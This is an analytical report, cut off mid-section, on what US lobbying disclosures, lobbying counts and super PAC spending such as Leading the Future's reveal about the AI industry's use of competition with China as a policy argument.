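# What lobbying disclosures and super PAC spending show about the AI industry's use of the China argument

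## The claim about China, and what US disclosure rules make public

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States try to influence federal policy through lobbyists, written submissions to the government and, since 2025, election committees such as the Leading the Future network. They often argue publicly that American developers are in a contest with Chinese ones, and that Washington should choose the policies that help win it. China framing means presenting a policy choice about AI as a matter of winning or losing that contest.

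Critics see the framing as cover for avoiding regulation. They can point to an OpenAI memo listing the company's priorities. According to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, Axios reported in March 2025 that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, had been at the White House discussing the list, whose stated aim was to help the country "stay ahead of China". It included preemption of state AI laws, "balanced" export controls, use of copyrighted material, investment in infrastructure and government adoption of AI. Most of these would help OpenAI even if China had no AI industry, so critics doubt the stated aim. That doesn't settle whether the aim is sincere, because a policy can help both a company and a country.

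Two items on that list, preemption and export controls, come up throughout the debate. Preemption is federal law or policy that blocks states from making their own AI rules, whether or not it puts a federal rule in their place. *Generative Influence* (2026), a report by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, describes a 2025 executive order by President Trump as an attempt to bar states from regulating AI. Export controls are US limits on selling advanced chips and related technology abroad, especially to China. Either side of an argument over export controls can use the China argument, because tighter controls keep the best chips from Chinese developers, while looser ones let American suppliers hold the Chinese market.

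The industry answers that the competition is real and that bad rules would make the United States lose it. In a submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in October 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030 and is building the power stations to do it. By the company's figures, China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States added 51. These figures support the claim that the competition is real, but they don't show that a particular rule, such as a safety-testing law, would slow American developers enough to matter.

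### Four claims inside the accusation

The accusation combines four claims: the industry spends heavily, it uses the China argument, it does so mainly to avoid regulation, and the argument changes policy. Each could be true while the others are false.

Financial records can show how much was spent. Spending on AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI Policy* (2026), although any such total depends on what counts as AI lobbying.

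To show that the industry uses China framing, a researcher needs its own words, such as speeches, submissions, testimony and adverts. The sample should include material in which China might not come up, and the count should cover rival arguments too. Otherwise a few striking quotations can pass for a pattern. *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, an Associated Press article carried by ABC News before the November 2024 election, illustrates the danger of assuming that lobbyists rely on the China argument. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who works on AI, told the reporter that lobbyists kept telling him "don't do what the EU has done." One congressman's recollection is weak evidence, but it comes from someone who was in the meetings.

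A company's purpose in making the argument is harder to establish. Internal documents or testimony from insiders would be direct evidence. Without them, we can look at how the company behaves. If it cites China to oppose state safety laws but drops the subject when the same argument would support controls on its own sales, there is some reason to think the argument is a convenience. There is less reason to think so if the company keeps making the argument against its own interests. The word "mainly" is also hard to prove, since executives may sincerely believe an argument that benefits their companies.

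The framing affected policy only if officials would have acted differently without it. Public Citizen judged that Congress had not meaningfully regulated AI as of early 2026, and the lawmakers and lobbyists in the Associated Press article credited the industry's campaign for the inaction. But most bills fail whether or not anyone lobbies against them, and lobbyists have an interest in appearing effective. Even if lobbying did stall the bills, Beyer's account suggests that warnings about Europe may have contributed more than warnings about China.

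### What an LD-2 contains

Most of the evidence about lobbying comes from filings under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA), the 1995 law that requires organisations to report paid federal lobbying. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) sets out the current rules. A lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 in a quarter, and an organisation with its own lobbyists must register if it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. A lobbyist is someone who is paid by a client, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20 percent of their working time for that client on lobbying over any three-month period. Registrants file an LD-2 report within 20 days of the end of each quarter.

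OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers the fourth quarter of 2025, is a typical in-house example.

| Field | What the filer enters | OpenAI's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Registrant and client | Who is filing, and for whom; a company with in-house lobbyists is its own client | OpenAI OpCo, LLC, for itself |
| Income or expenses | One total for the quarter, to the nearest $10,000 | $890,000 |
| General issue area | A code from a fixed list, with a separate page for each | Computer industry; copyright; science and technology |
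| Specific issues | Free text, including bill numbers | On the copyright page: "Artificial intelligence, copyright" |
| Institutions contacted | Chambers of Congress and federal agencies | Both chambers and the White House Office; on the science page also Commerce and Labor |
| Lobbyists | Names, and recent government posts of anyone new | Four people |

A last line covers the interest of any foreign entity in the issues.

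When a trade association lobbies, the filing lists the association as the client. It names a member company only if that company contributes more than $5,000 in the quarter and takes an active part in directing the work. The list of lobbyists leaves out people below the 20 percent threshold, who can include the most influential person to meet with officials. In the guidance's example, a defence contractor's chief executive flies to Washington to press for a contract renewal. The company must count the plane ticket and a share of the executive's salary as lobbying expenses, but it does not name the executive as a lobbyist.

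The dollar amount on a lobbying report means different things depending on who files it. An outside firm reports income from the client. A company with in-house lobbyists reports its expenses, including what it pays outside firms, so adding the two amounts counts those payments twice. Two companies with identical activities can also report different totals, because companies may choose between the LDA's definition of lobbying and definitions from tax law. Those that choose the tax definitions may not subtract state, local and grassroots lobbying from the total.

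Filers must give a good-faith estimate of their income or expenses. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, estimates that 94 percent of LD-2 filers had documents confirming these amounts for the year to mid-2025. Of those who reported lobbying the Senate, 84 percent had documents confirming that activity.

### What it leaves out

The form has no field for the client's position, so a company that lobbies for a bill and one that lobbies against it can file identical text. *AI Lobby Expands*, an article about the 2024 filings, says the filings show that an organisation tried to influence AI policy, but not in which direction.

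The LD-2 form also has no field for arguments. OpenAI's report for the fourth quarter of 2025 contains no mention of China, although the company submitted its comparison of Chinese and American power capacity to the White House that same quarter. The absence of China from an LD-2 therefore doesn't show that a company avoided the China argument. Microsoft's in-house report in the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2024), signed on 21 October 2024, lists "U.S.-China Trade Relations" on its trade page, but that entry records only a topic, which Microsoft could have raised for reasons unrelated to AI rules.

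Filers can also describe China-related business without naming China. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* reports that the lobbying firm Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck, working for the chipmaker Nvidia, disclosed issues "related to international trade in the semiconductor industry". Nvidia had recently won the Trump administration's approval to sell AI chips to China. A reader would need to know this from outside the filing to guess that the phrase might cover those sales.

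In principle, the free text should be more informative. The filing instructions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Page Two* tell filers in capital letters to "BE SPECIFIC" and warn that bill numbers alone are not enough. The entry should inform the public of the client's specific issues without any outside help. Some filers volunteer more than the rules require. A *Lobbying Report* (2026) that Jeffrey H. Starr signed in July 2026 describes its subject as including "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence" and lists bills on chip exports, among them the Chip Security Act. Such wording strongly hints at a stance. OpenAI filled in the same box more cautiously, with a few generic words.

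In the contacts field, filers enter an institution, such as "Senate" or "Department of Agriculture", but not the senator, committee or office they contacted. The computer-industry page of Microsoft's October 2024 report lists 37 issues, both chambers of Congress and 25 federal agencies, without showing which issues were raised with which agency. Spending can't be broken down by issue either, because the total on the front page covers every issue in the report.

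Most public campaigning also falls outside the reported sum. In the guidance's example, a corporation that wants a bypass built hires one firm to help produce a lobbying plan and another to place adverts urging citizens to contact their representatives. The corporation must report the cost of the plan but not the advertising media fees. According to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media 'Unlobbyists' Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure* (2026), the use of influencers, paid grassroots mobilisation, public relations messaging and polling are also largely exempt. These are the activities in which an argument about China would be spelled out for an audience.

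### Microsoft and West Front Strategies

One small filing shows how much these gaps matter. *Feeling the Elephant*, Hillier's essay on what lobbying data can reveal about AI policy, quotes a report that the Washington firm West Front Strategies filed on its work for Microsoft in the fourth quarter of 2024. Microsoft paid the firm $60,000. The firm named three lobbyists, all trained lawyers: a former Democratic congressional aide, a former aide to the Republican Senate leader Mitch McConnell, and a former Justice Department official. One issue entry combines emerging technologies, AI, cloud computing, supply chain security, online platforms' legal liability, privacy and government surveillance. Two other sections cover antitrust and two patent bills.

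West Front announced a merger with another firm, S-3 Group, on 30 October 2024, according to S-3 Group's *News & Views*, so a search for the account in the Senate's database has to cover both names. The fourth-quarter text given here comes from Hillier's quotation. It is consistent with West Front's earlier reports for Microsoft, which the news organisation ProPublica reproduces. The report for the first quarter of 2024 lists the same $60,000 and uses almost the same wording.

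A reader can infer from the filing that Microsoft paid West Front between $55,000 and $65,000, allowing for rounding, and that AI was among the lobbying subjects. The lobbyists' careers suggest that Microsoft wanted access to both parties. Hillier points out that nobody can tell which subjects the lobbyists discussed thoroughly and which they only mentioned, or whom they met. The filing also doesn't show whether Microsoft wanted more or less AI regulation. "Supply chain security" might refer to Chinese suppliers or, just as easily, to the software that federal agencies buy.

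The earlier reports make it even harder to treat the $60,000 as money spent on AI. ProPublica lists the same figure for all 27 quarters from the third quarter of 2017 to the first of 2024. AI first appeared in the descriptions in late 2018, was absent from 2020 through 2022, and reappeared in the first quarter of 2023. The fee looks like a standing retainer, which Microsoft would probably have paid whatever was on the agenda. Yet a researcher who searched the filings for "artificial intelligence" and added up the money would find nothing from West Front for the end of 2022 and $60,000 for the start of 2023. That would look like a surge in AI lobbying, but the only change was the addition of those two words to the description.

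### Super PACs and dark-money groups

Election spending falls under different disclosure rules. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. In its reports to the Federal Election Commission, it must name everyone who gives it more than $200 in a year. When it pays for an advert for or against a candidate, it must also name the candidate and state whether the advert supports or opposes them, whereas an LD-2 does not require filers to state whether they support or oppose a bill.

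A dark-money group is a nonprofit, usually organised under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, that can pay for political messages without naming its donors. Its annual tax return lists its total income and spending, but the public version omits the donors' names. If the group urges people to vote for or against a candidate, it must report that spending to the Federal Election Commission, though it seldom has to identify whose money it used. Adverts that argue for a policy and mention no candidate are usually exempt from election reporting. A nonprofit can also give to a super PAC, whose report then lists the nonprofit but not the nonprofit's own donors.

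Neither kind of group has to file its arguments with the government, but both have to give voters reasons in order to persuade them. Anyone can record an advert, transcribe it and check whether it presents an AI policy as a way to beat China. A lobbyist's conversation with a Senate aide leaves no such record. Adverts are therefore much better evidence than LD-2s that a group uses China framing, although the same companies may make different arguments to legislators in private.

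How far an advert can be traced to a company depends on what kind of group paid for it. Super PACs publicly list their donors, while a dark-money group's backers may be unknown. Leading the Future has both a super PAC and a tied nonprofit, Build American AI, so the same China argument can reach voters with or without its donors being named.

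## What the lobbying counts measure

### Clients

OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in US politics, counts the organisations that lobby on AI. According to *AI Lobby Expands*, its researchers search lobbying reports for "AI" and "artificial intelligence" and count the clients in the matching reports. They found 460 clients for 2023, over 190 percent more than in 2022, according to an Associated Press article on ABC News. That implies a 2022 total of just under 160. CNBC's analysis of OpenSecrets data put the rise at 185 percent, according to Gizmodo's *The AI Industry Has a Not So Secret Weapon* (2024).

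The count for 2024 was 648 clients. Tech Edition's *AI companies increased federal lobbying in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025) gave 458 for 2023 and called the change a "141% year-over-year increase". The increase was actually 41 percent, because the 2024 total was 141 percent of the 2023 total. The mistake hides a sharp slowdown in growth. The count reportedly reached 774 in 2025, which would be a further rise of 19 percent.

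Part-year figures can mislead in the other direction by understating growth. The Associated Press article, published before the end of 2024, reported 462 clients for that year and said the number had grown slightly. A client enters the annual count the first time it reports lobbying on AI that year, so the count can only rise as later quarters come in. Comparing part of 2024 with all of 2023 made it look as if growth had nearly stopped.

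A client that mentions AI once in a long list of issues counts the same as one that lobbies on little else. These clients' spending is just as hard to interpret. *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, a report for Public Citizen (Cheng and Tanglis, 2024), cites OpenSecrets' finding that the organisations lobbying on AI in 2023 spent $957 million on federal lobbying that year. That sum covers every issue they lobbied on, not only AI.

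### Lobbyists and lobbyist–client pairs

Public Citizen's February 2026 report counts both lobbyists and their clients. Public Citizen searched the House database of lobbying reports from 2020 through 2025 for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centres and a few related terms such as "facial recognition". The report counts a person as an AI lobbyist for any year in which they reported lobbying on one of these subjects at least once.

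The report also counts lobbyist–client pairs. A pair is one lobbyist working for one client, so a lobbyist with five AI clients counts as five pairs.

| Year | OpenSecrets: clients | Public Citizen: clients | Public Citizen: lobbyists | Public Citizen: pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Just under 160 (implied) | 304 | 1,332 | 1,672 |
| 2023 | About 460 | 594 | 2,210 | 3,555 |
| 2024 | 648 | 821 | 3,101 | 4,792 |
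| 2025 | 774 (reportedly) | 1,024 | 3,570 | 6,110 |

In 2025, 3,570 lobbyists reported work on AI. They made up 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 percent in 2022. The number of AI lobbyists grew by 168 percent over those three years. The number of lobbyist-client pairs grew by 265 percent, because the average AI lobbyist reported AI work for 1.7 clients in 2025, up from 1.3 in 2022.

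The number of pairs per client rose only from 5.5 to 6.0, so almost all the growth came from more organisations reporting AI rather than from each using more lobbyists. Many of the lobbyists who began reporting AI were probably already working in Washington and simply added it to their reports, as West Front did for Microsoft in early 2023. The total number of federal lobbyists rose by about 1,000 between 2022 and 2025, while the number reporting AI rose by more than 2,200.

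Public Citizen finds more clients than OpenSecrets mainly because it searches for more terms. A carmaker that lobbies on autonomous vehicles without writing "AI" appears in Public Citizen's count but not in OpenSecrets's. The extra terms may not explain the whole gap, since 90 percent of Public Citizen's AI lobbyists in 2025 matched the search for "AI" or a variant of it.

The choice of search terms also changes the growth rate. From 2022 to 2023, the number of clients rose by about 190 percent in the OpenSecrets count and by 95 percent in Public Citizen's. Companies were lobbying on self-driving cars well before ChatGPT appeared, so a search that includes that topic starts from a higher base.

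Cheng and Tanglis's headline figure of more than 3,400 lobbyists for 2023 counts pairs rather than people. They found 3,410 pairs but only 2,136 people. The 2026 report gives 2,210 people for the same year. Its counts of both pairs and people are slightly higher because its search also included data centres. A reader who compared the two reports' headline figures would conclude that AI lobbying had grown by 5 percent in two years, when the number of people had grown by 62 percent.

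The web version of Public Citizen's 2026 report says in one place that the number of data-centre lobbyists grew by nearly 500 percent in three years, and in another that it grew by 449 percent. The number rose from 68 in 2022 to 406 in 2025, an increase of 497 percent, which is the figure in the PDF. The 449 percent figure matches the increase since 2023, when there were 74.

Public Citizen classes 5,016 of the 6,110 pairs in 2025 (82 percent) as corporate, meaning that the client was a company or a corporate trade group. It also reports that software and services companies account for 30 percent of AI lobbyists, but that percentage seems to leave out the non-corporate pairs. Those companies account for 24 percent of all pairs.

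The number of AI lobbyists a company has only loosely tracks its stake in AI rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce tops the list of clients with the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63, Meta with 55 and the tax-software company Intuit with 51. Nvidia had 28, the same as Walmart, and OpenAI and Anthropic had too few to make the list. Public Citizen points out that these lobbyists work on many issues besides AI, and a large company with dozens of them will rank high once its reports mention AI.

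### Money

Company spending shows the AI developers' own lobbying more clearly. Tech Edition reports that OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and Anthropic spent $280,000. Both have since increased their spending more than tenfold, though Meta still spends far more.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $24.2 million | $26.29 million | $13.1 million |
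| Anthropic | $720,000 | $3.1 million | $3.53 million |
| OpenAI | $1.76 million | Just under $3 million | $2.22 million |

Meta's 2024 figure comes from Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). The 2025 figures for Meta and OpenAI come from Issue One, a nonprofit that works to reduce the influence of money in politics, as reported by Raw Story. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* cites the Financial Times for the two AI labs' half-year totals. Anthropic's 2025 total comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Meta's half-year total is the sum of the second-quarter figure in that article and the first-quarter figure in Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

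Anthropic passed OpenAI in lobbying spending in 2025 and spent 59 percent more in the first half of 2026. Meta spent almost nine times as much as OpenAI in 2025, but it is unknown how much of that concerned AI. Axios reported that Meta's lobbyists also worked on children's online safety, privacy and energy infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026.

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, again the most of any Big Tech company, according to the news site Semafor's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). The news division of the Project On Government Oversight put combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at $7.5 million for the same quarter in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). That was 23 percent more than in the second quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier.

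POGO's total doesn't fit the earlier figures, however. It implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, while the amounts in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have added outside firms' income to the companies' own expenses, which would count some payments twice. Its percentages are probably sound if it used one method throughout, but the difference between its $7.5 million total and the earlier $4.4 million doesn't show that spending rose by 70 percent.

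Totals for groups of companies depend heavily on which companies are included. Issue One's total of $71 million for 2025 covers eight companies, including ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, which spent $8.3 million and is unlikely to argue for beating China. Figures for individual companies also vary by source. Issue One reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $16.62 million in 2025, while *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* cites a Bloomberg figure of $13.10 million.

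*Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (Issue One, 2026) also counts lobbyists, not just those working on AI. It finds that six companies hired 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026. Meta had 86 of them, more than the 55 whom Public Citizen linked to AI in all of 2025.

The total of almost $130 million for AI lobbying in 2025 is meant to include only money spent on AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* explains that analysts searched for more than 30 keywords, including "big data", "robotics" and "smart glasses", and added up the income that outside lobbying firms reported from the matching clients. The result is too high in one respect, because it includes a firm's whole fee even if AI was one issue among many, as it was for West Front.

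In other respects the total is too low. It leaves out the lobbying reports that companies file for themselves, which cover most of the cost of their in-house lobbyists. It also leaves out advisers who don't register as lobbyists for a client. For example, the defence company TurbineOne pays the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners for help with its AI messaging, but Forbes Tate doesn't disclose the fees because it isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne.

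Bloomberg's later figures may use yet another method. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) puts AI lobbying revenue at more than $53 million in the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from a year earlier, which implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025. But the earlier article described $37.2 million, for the fourth quarter of 2025, as a record, so the two series can't be measuring the same thing.

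### China in the lobbying reports

Nobody who produced these counts searched the filings for the China argument, and a search would have found little, because the LD-2 has no field for arguments. The body of Public Citizen's 2026 report mentions the race with China once, in a passage about the AI Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group launched in November 2025 whose members include Meta, Microsoft, Google, ExxonMobil and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. One of the coalition's aims is to "fortify our nation's security in the AI race against China".

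This is a clear use of the China argument by a coalition that includes several of the largest AI companies. But Public Citizen took the words from the coalition's website, and the coalition had not yet appeared in any lobbying disclosure when the report came out. The report's only example of the argument therefore comes from outside the data it analyses.

Cheng and Tanglis also mention China once, when they describe a Pentagon programme that would use autonomous drones against Chinese missile strength in a conflict over Taiwan. The passage is about the military's plans, not what lobbyists told officials.

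Press summaries of the filings sometimes list China as a subject. The Next Web, for example, names trade, China, taxes and export controls as common lobbying subjects for the big technology companies in the second quarter of 2026. The word "China" identifies only a topic, as in Microsoft's 2024 entry on trade relations, and so does "export controls". Anthropic and Nvidia both report lobbying on export controls but take opposite positions on selling chips to China.

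Reporters learn more by talking to the people involved. Bloomberg Government reported in December 2025 that lobbyists and executives at the White House were pressing for strategies to ensure US dominance. Some of the AI companies' opponents also appeal to foreign competition. Mitch Glazier, head of the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), told Bloomberg Government that weaker copyright protection would mean "giving away American IP to the rest of the world". The record companies he represents want AI companies to respect their copyrights, so he was using a national-interest argument for restricting AI developers.

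### Whether lobbying "throttled" regulation

Public Citizen writes that the surge in lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI", a claim that goes beyond the counts. The counts show that lobbying grew while Congress passed no major AI law. They also make unequal access plausible, since the 30 clients with the most AI lobbyists were all companies or corporate trade groups. Max Tegmark, who researches AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the Associated Press that academics trying to be heard over the lobbying were like people trying to talk in the front row of a heavy metal concert.

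Lobbyists may not need to oppose a bill to slow it down. Craig Albright, the top lobbyist at the Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, said in the same ABC News article that educating members of Congress was "the primary thing that we do." Varun Krovi, who lobbies for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, said that briefings build trust because the lobbyist isn't asking for a vote. If lawmakers learn about AI mostly from the companies that make it, they may come to share those companies' view of which rules are reasonable. This influence is plausible, but a count of lobbyists can't show that it happened.

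The timing also fits a different explanation, that the prospect of regulation attracts lobbyists. Cheng and Tanglis attribute the growth in 2023 partly to President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October. The number of lobbyists hired to influence the White House on AI rose from 323 in the first quarter to 931 in the fourth. Regulation increased too. Biden signed the order despite the lobbying, and in early 2024 the Commerce Department began requiring some developers to disclose safety test results before release.

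The far larger lobbying force of 2025 also didn't get everything the industry might have wanted. That summer, according to Bloomberg Government, Trump's allies in Congress tried to use the tax-and-spending bill to bar states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but lawmakers removed the measure at the last minute. Major AI companies prefer a single federal standard to separate state rules. Trump's December executive order against state AI laws was closer to what they wanted, though the counts can't show whether lobbying produced it.

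A larger problem for the throttling claim is that the clients want different things. In 2023, Cheng and Tanglis found 53 financial firms, 43 media companies, 28 healthcare organisations and 12 labour unions among the 566 clients lobbying on AI. In 2025, the American Hospital Association had 28 AI lobbyists and Netflix had 30. The fact that these organisations lobbied on AI doesn't show that they wanted weak rules for AI developers.

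Some corporate clients wanted stronger AI regulation. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, and the American Society of Composers, Authors, and Publishers paid registered lobbyists more than Anthropic did, according to Bloomberg Government. A high corporate share of AI lobbying therefore doesn't mean the same share opposed regulation.

AI developers also disagree with one another about regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but POGO's article notes that some companies favour more oversight. Anthropic, which now outspends OpenAI, reported lobbying on AI safety standards and export controls in the second quarter of 2026. The filing doesn't show whether it wanted strict standards, but in November 2024 the company publicly called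 for legislation within 18 months. Treating all "AI lobbying" money as spent against regulation would therefore miscount at least some of Anthropic's millions.

To show that lobbying stopped a particular bill, a researcher would have to find out who opposed it, which lawmakers they reached, and whether those lawmakers changed their position as a result. Public Citizen's report doesn't follow any bill in this way.

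## Leading the Future's money and its messages about China

Lobbying reports contain almost nothing about China, but the founders of Leading the Future mentioned it in the press release that launched the network in August 2025. They promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority", or make AI's benefits harder to deliver (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). They didn't name a particular policy in that passage. The network's leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, told the Wall Street Journal more plainly that they were fighting people who wanted to slow AI down and create a "patchwork of regulation". According to The Next Web (2026), the industry connects the two ideas by arguing that 50 sets of state rules would slow American developers and give China an advantage, which makes competition with China an argument for preemption.

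The first backers included OpenAI president Greg Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the AI company Perplexity, the investor Ron Conway, and Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data company Palantir. They hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 Fairshake helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, a crypto sceptic, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a huge fund, attacking candidates who want rules the industry opposes, and rewarding friendly candidates in both parties.

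The two networks also share people. Vlasto is a spokesman for Fairshake, and a16z's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $70 million to Fairshake and similar groups in the previous election cycle, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. They paid to shape regulation of another industry they invest in before they did the same for AI. This is some reason to think they would have opposed strict AI rules even without Chinese competition, though they may also believe what they say about China.

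### Announced money and reported money

Leading the Future announced much more money than its filings showed. By October 2025 it had announced raising $100 million, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found that the network's reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) showed receipts of only $50.8 million by the end of the year. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, later gave the total raised as $125 million.

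In April 2026 Leading the Future announced a total of more than $140 million for itself and its affiliates, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Filings through the end of March showed about half of that. In *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs*, a report for Public Citizen, Claypool (2026) counted $75.1 million in contributions.

Some of the missing money may have gone to Build American AI, the network's dark-money nonprofit, and some may have been pledged but not given. *The Influence Machine*, by the blogger itbb, describes the $140 million as "contributions and commitments". The network had said that Brockman and his wife, Anna, would give $50 million in two halves, but *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the second half never arrived. It isn't clear whether the announced totals included that second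 $25 million.

Almost all the disclosed money came from a few people. In 2025, Andreessen and Horowitz gave $12.5 million each, the Brockmans gave $25 million, and everyone else gave less than $1 million. In the first quarter of 2026, a16z and its founders supplied all $25 million that the main super PAC raised. Claypool attributes $50 million to a16z, while filings reviewed by Fortune list $25 million from each founder. Claypool's finding that two-thirds of the network's money is corporate depends on counting that $50 million as the firm's.

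The Tech Oversight Project's press release *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) lists OpenAI as a funder, which may overstate the company's part. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published in June, states that the company has never donated to a super PAC, that the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity, and that no outside political group represents its views.

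OpenAI and Leading the Future were perhaps less separate at the start. Claypool cites a Wall Street Journal report that Brockman and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, both helped start the network. Brockman later told staff he felt terrible about how much of a distraction it had become, and in July some OpenAI employees pledged a total of over $200,000 to a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. An advert from Leading the Future is therefore poor evidence of what OpenAI as a company thinks about China.

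Industry-wide totals further obscure these differences. Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that wants stricter campaign-finance rules, published *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* in September 2026. The report finds that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and dark-money groups before the midterms. Those donors include Anthropic, which funds a group that wants tighter AI rules, so the total doesn't measure spending against regulation.

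Claypool uses a narrower measure, which counts only contributions of $5,000 or more from for-profit corporations to federal super PACs and similar committees. Claypool uses the term "corporate supremacist" for super PACs that put their business backers' interests ahead of any party or candidate. Big Tech and AI corporations gave $60 million by this measure, including $50.1 million to Leading the Future, while crypto corporations gave $189 million. The figures leave out Anthropic's gift to a nonprofit and the $65 million that Meta put into state-level super PACs. They are good evidence of spending, but the report doesn't discuss the China argument.

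### The complaint about Delaware firms

Leading the Future passes much of its money to two other super PACs, American Mission, which backs Republicans, and Think Big, which backs Democrats. It sent each $15 million in the first half of 2026. Super PACs must report whom they pay as well as who pays them, and in May the Campaign Legal Center alleged in a complaint to the FEC that American Mission and Think Big had hidden the real recipients. The complaint, summarised in the group's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026), rests partly on inference.

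Think Big reported paying 96.8 percent of its disbursements, over $6.4 million, to Lantern Production Consultants LLC. American Mission paid 94.4 percent, over $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. Both LLCs are Delaware companies that registered on the same day and give mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* argues that such new and obscure firms could hardly have provided so many services themselves and must have passed the work to established vendors.

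By late October the Leading the Future network had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). If the allegation is correct, the public doesn't know which consultants made the adverts, though it would still know who gave to the super PACs and which candidates they supported.

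### China in the election adverts

The network's clearest use of China in an election advert came from American Mission. The advert, which ran before the Texas primary in March 2026, promoted Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress, as a "MAGA warrior" who supported investment in Texas technology to "defeat China". It never mentioned AI. According to The Texas Tribune, American Mission spent about $372,000 airing the advert, and about $747,000 supporting Gober through late February. Gober won the nomination.

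The advert is a borderline case of China framing. It presents technology investment as a way to beat China and gives China as a reason to vote for Gober, but it doesn't ask viewers to support any AI policy. A viewer wouldn't learn from it that AI was the technology its sponsors cared about, or that they wanted Congress to override state AI laws.

Many of the network's adverts may not mention AI explicitly. The Texas Tribune found that most adverts from AI-linked super PACs did not, at a time when polls showed that most voters were sceptical of it. American Mission's television advert for Jessica Steinmann, another Texas Republican, promised that she would "promote and advance American innovation", support the police and make life more affordable. But on her own website, Steinmann called for cutting regulations to ensure AI dominance over China. Jace Yarbrough, whom American Mission also supported,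 listed beating China on AI as a priority.

Those are the candidates' words, and American Mission may have chosen the candidates because they already held such views. Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Tribune that the AI groups' strategy was "to elect kindred spirits". The websites show that the network supports people who use the China argument, which is weaker evidence than an advert using it would be.

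Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of how many of the network's adverts mention China. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, uses FEC filings to track Leading the Future's spending, and the writer Molly White's Tech Influence Watch tracks AI super PACs more broadly, but both cover spending rather than the adverts' content. A useful count would need transcripts of all the adverts and would weight each advert by what the network spent on it. The Gober advert shows that the network has used China to try to win votes, but without such a count it is unclear how often.

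### The influencer campaign

Build American AI used the China argument much more openly. When the nonprofit launched in October 2025, it planned to spend at least $10 million on adverts by the following spring. Its organisers said it would press for federal rather than state regulation of AI. On May 1, 2026, WIRED reported that the group was also paying social media influencers.

The campaign had two phases, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. In the first, influencers praised American AI in ordinary posts about family routines or getting organised. In April, for example, the family and sports influencer Megan Linke posted a video about using AI to stay organised, and added that it was important to keep building the technology in the United States. In the second, the organisers wanted influencers to talk about China directly.

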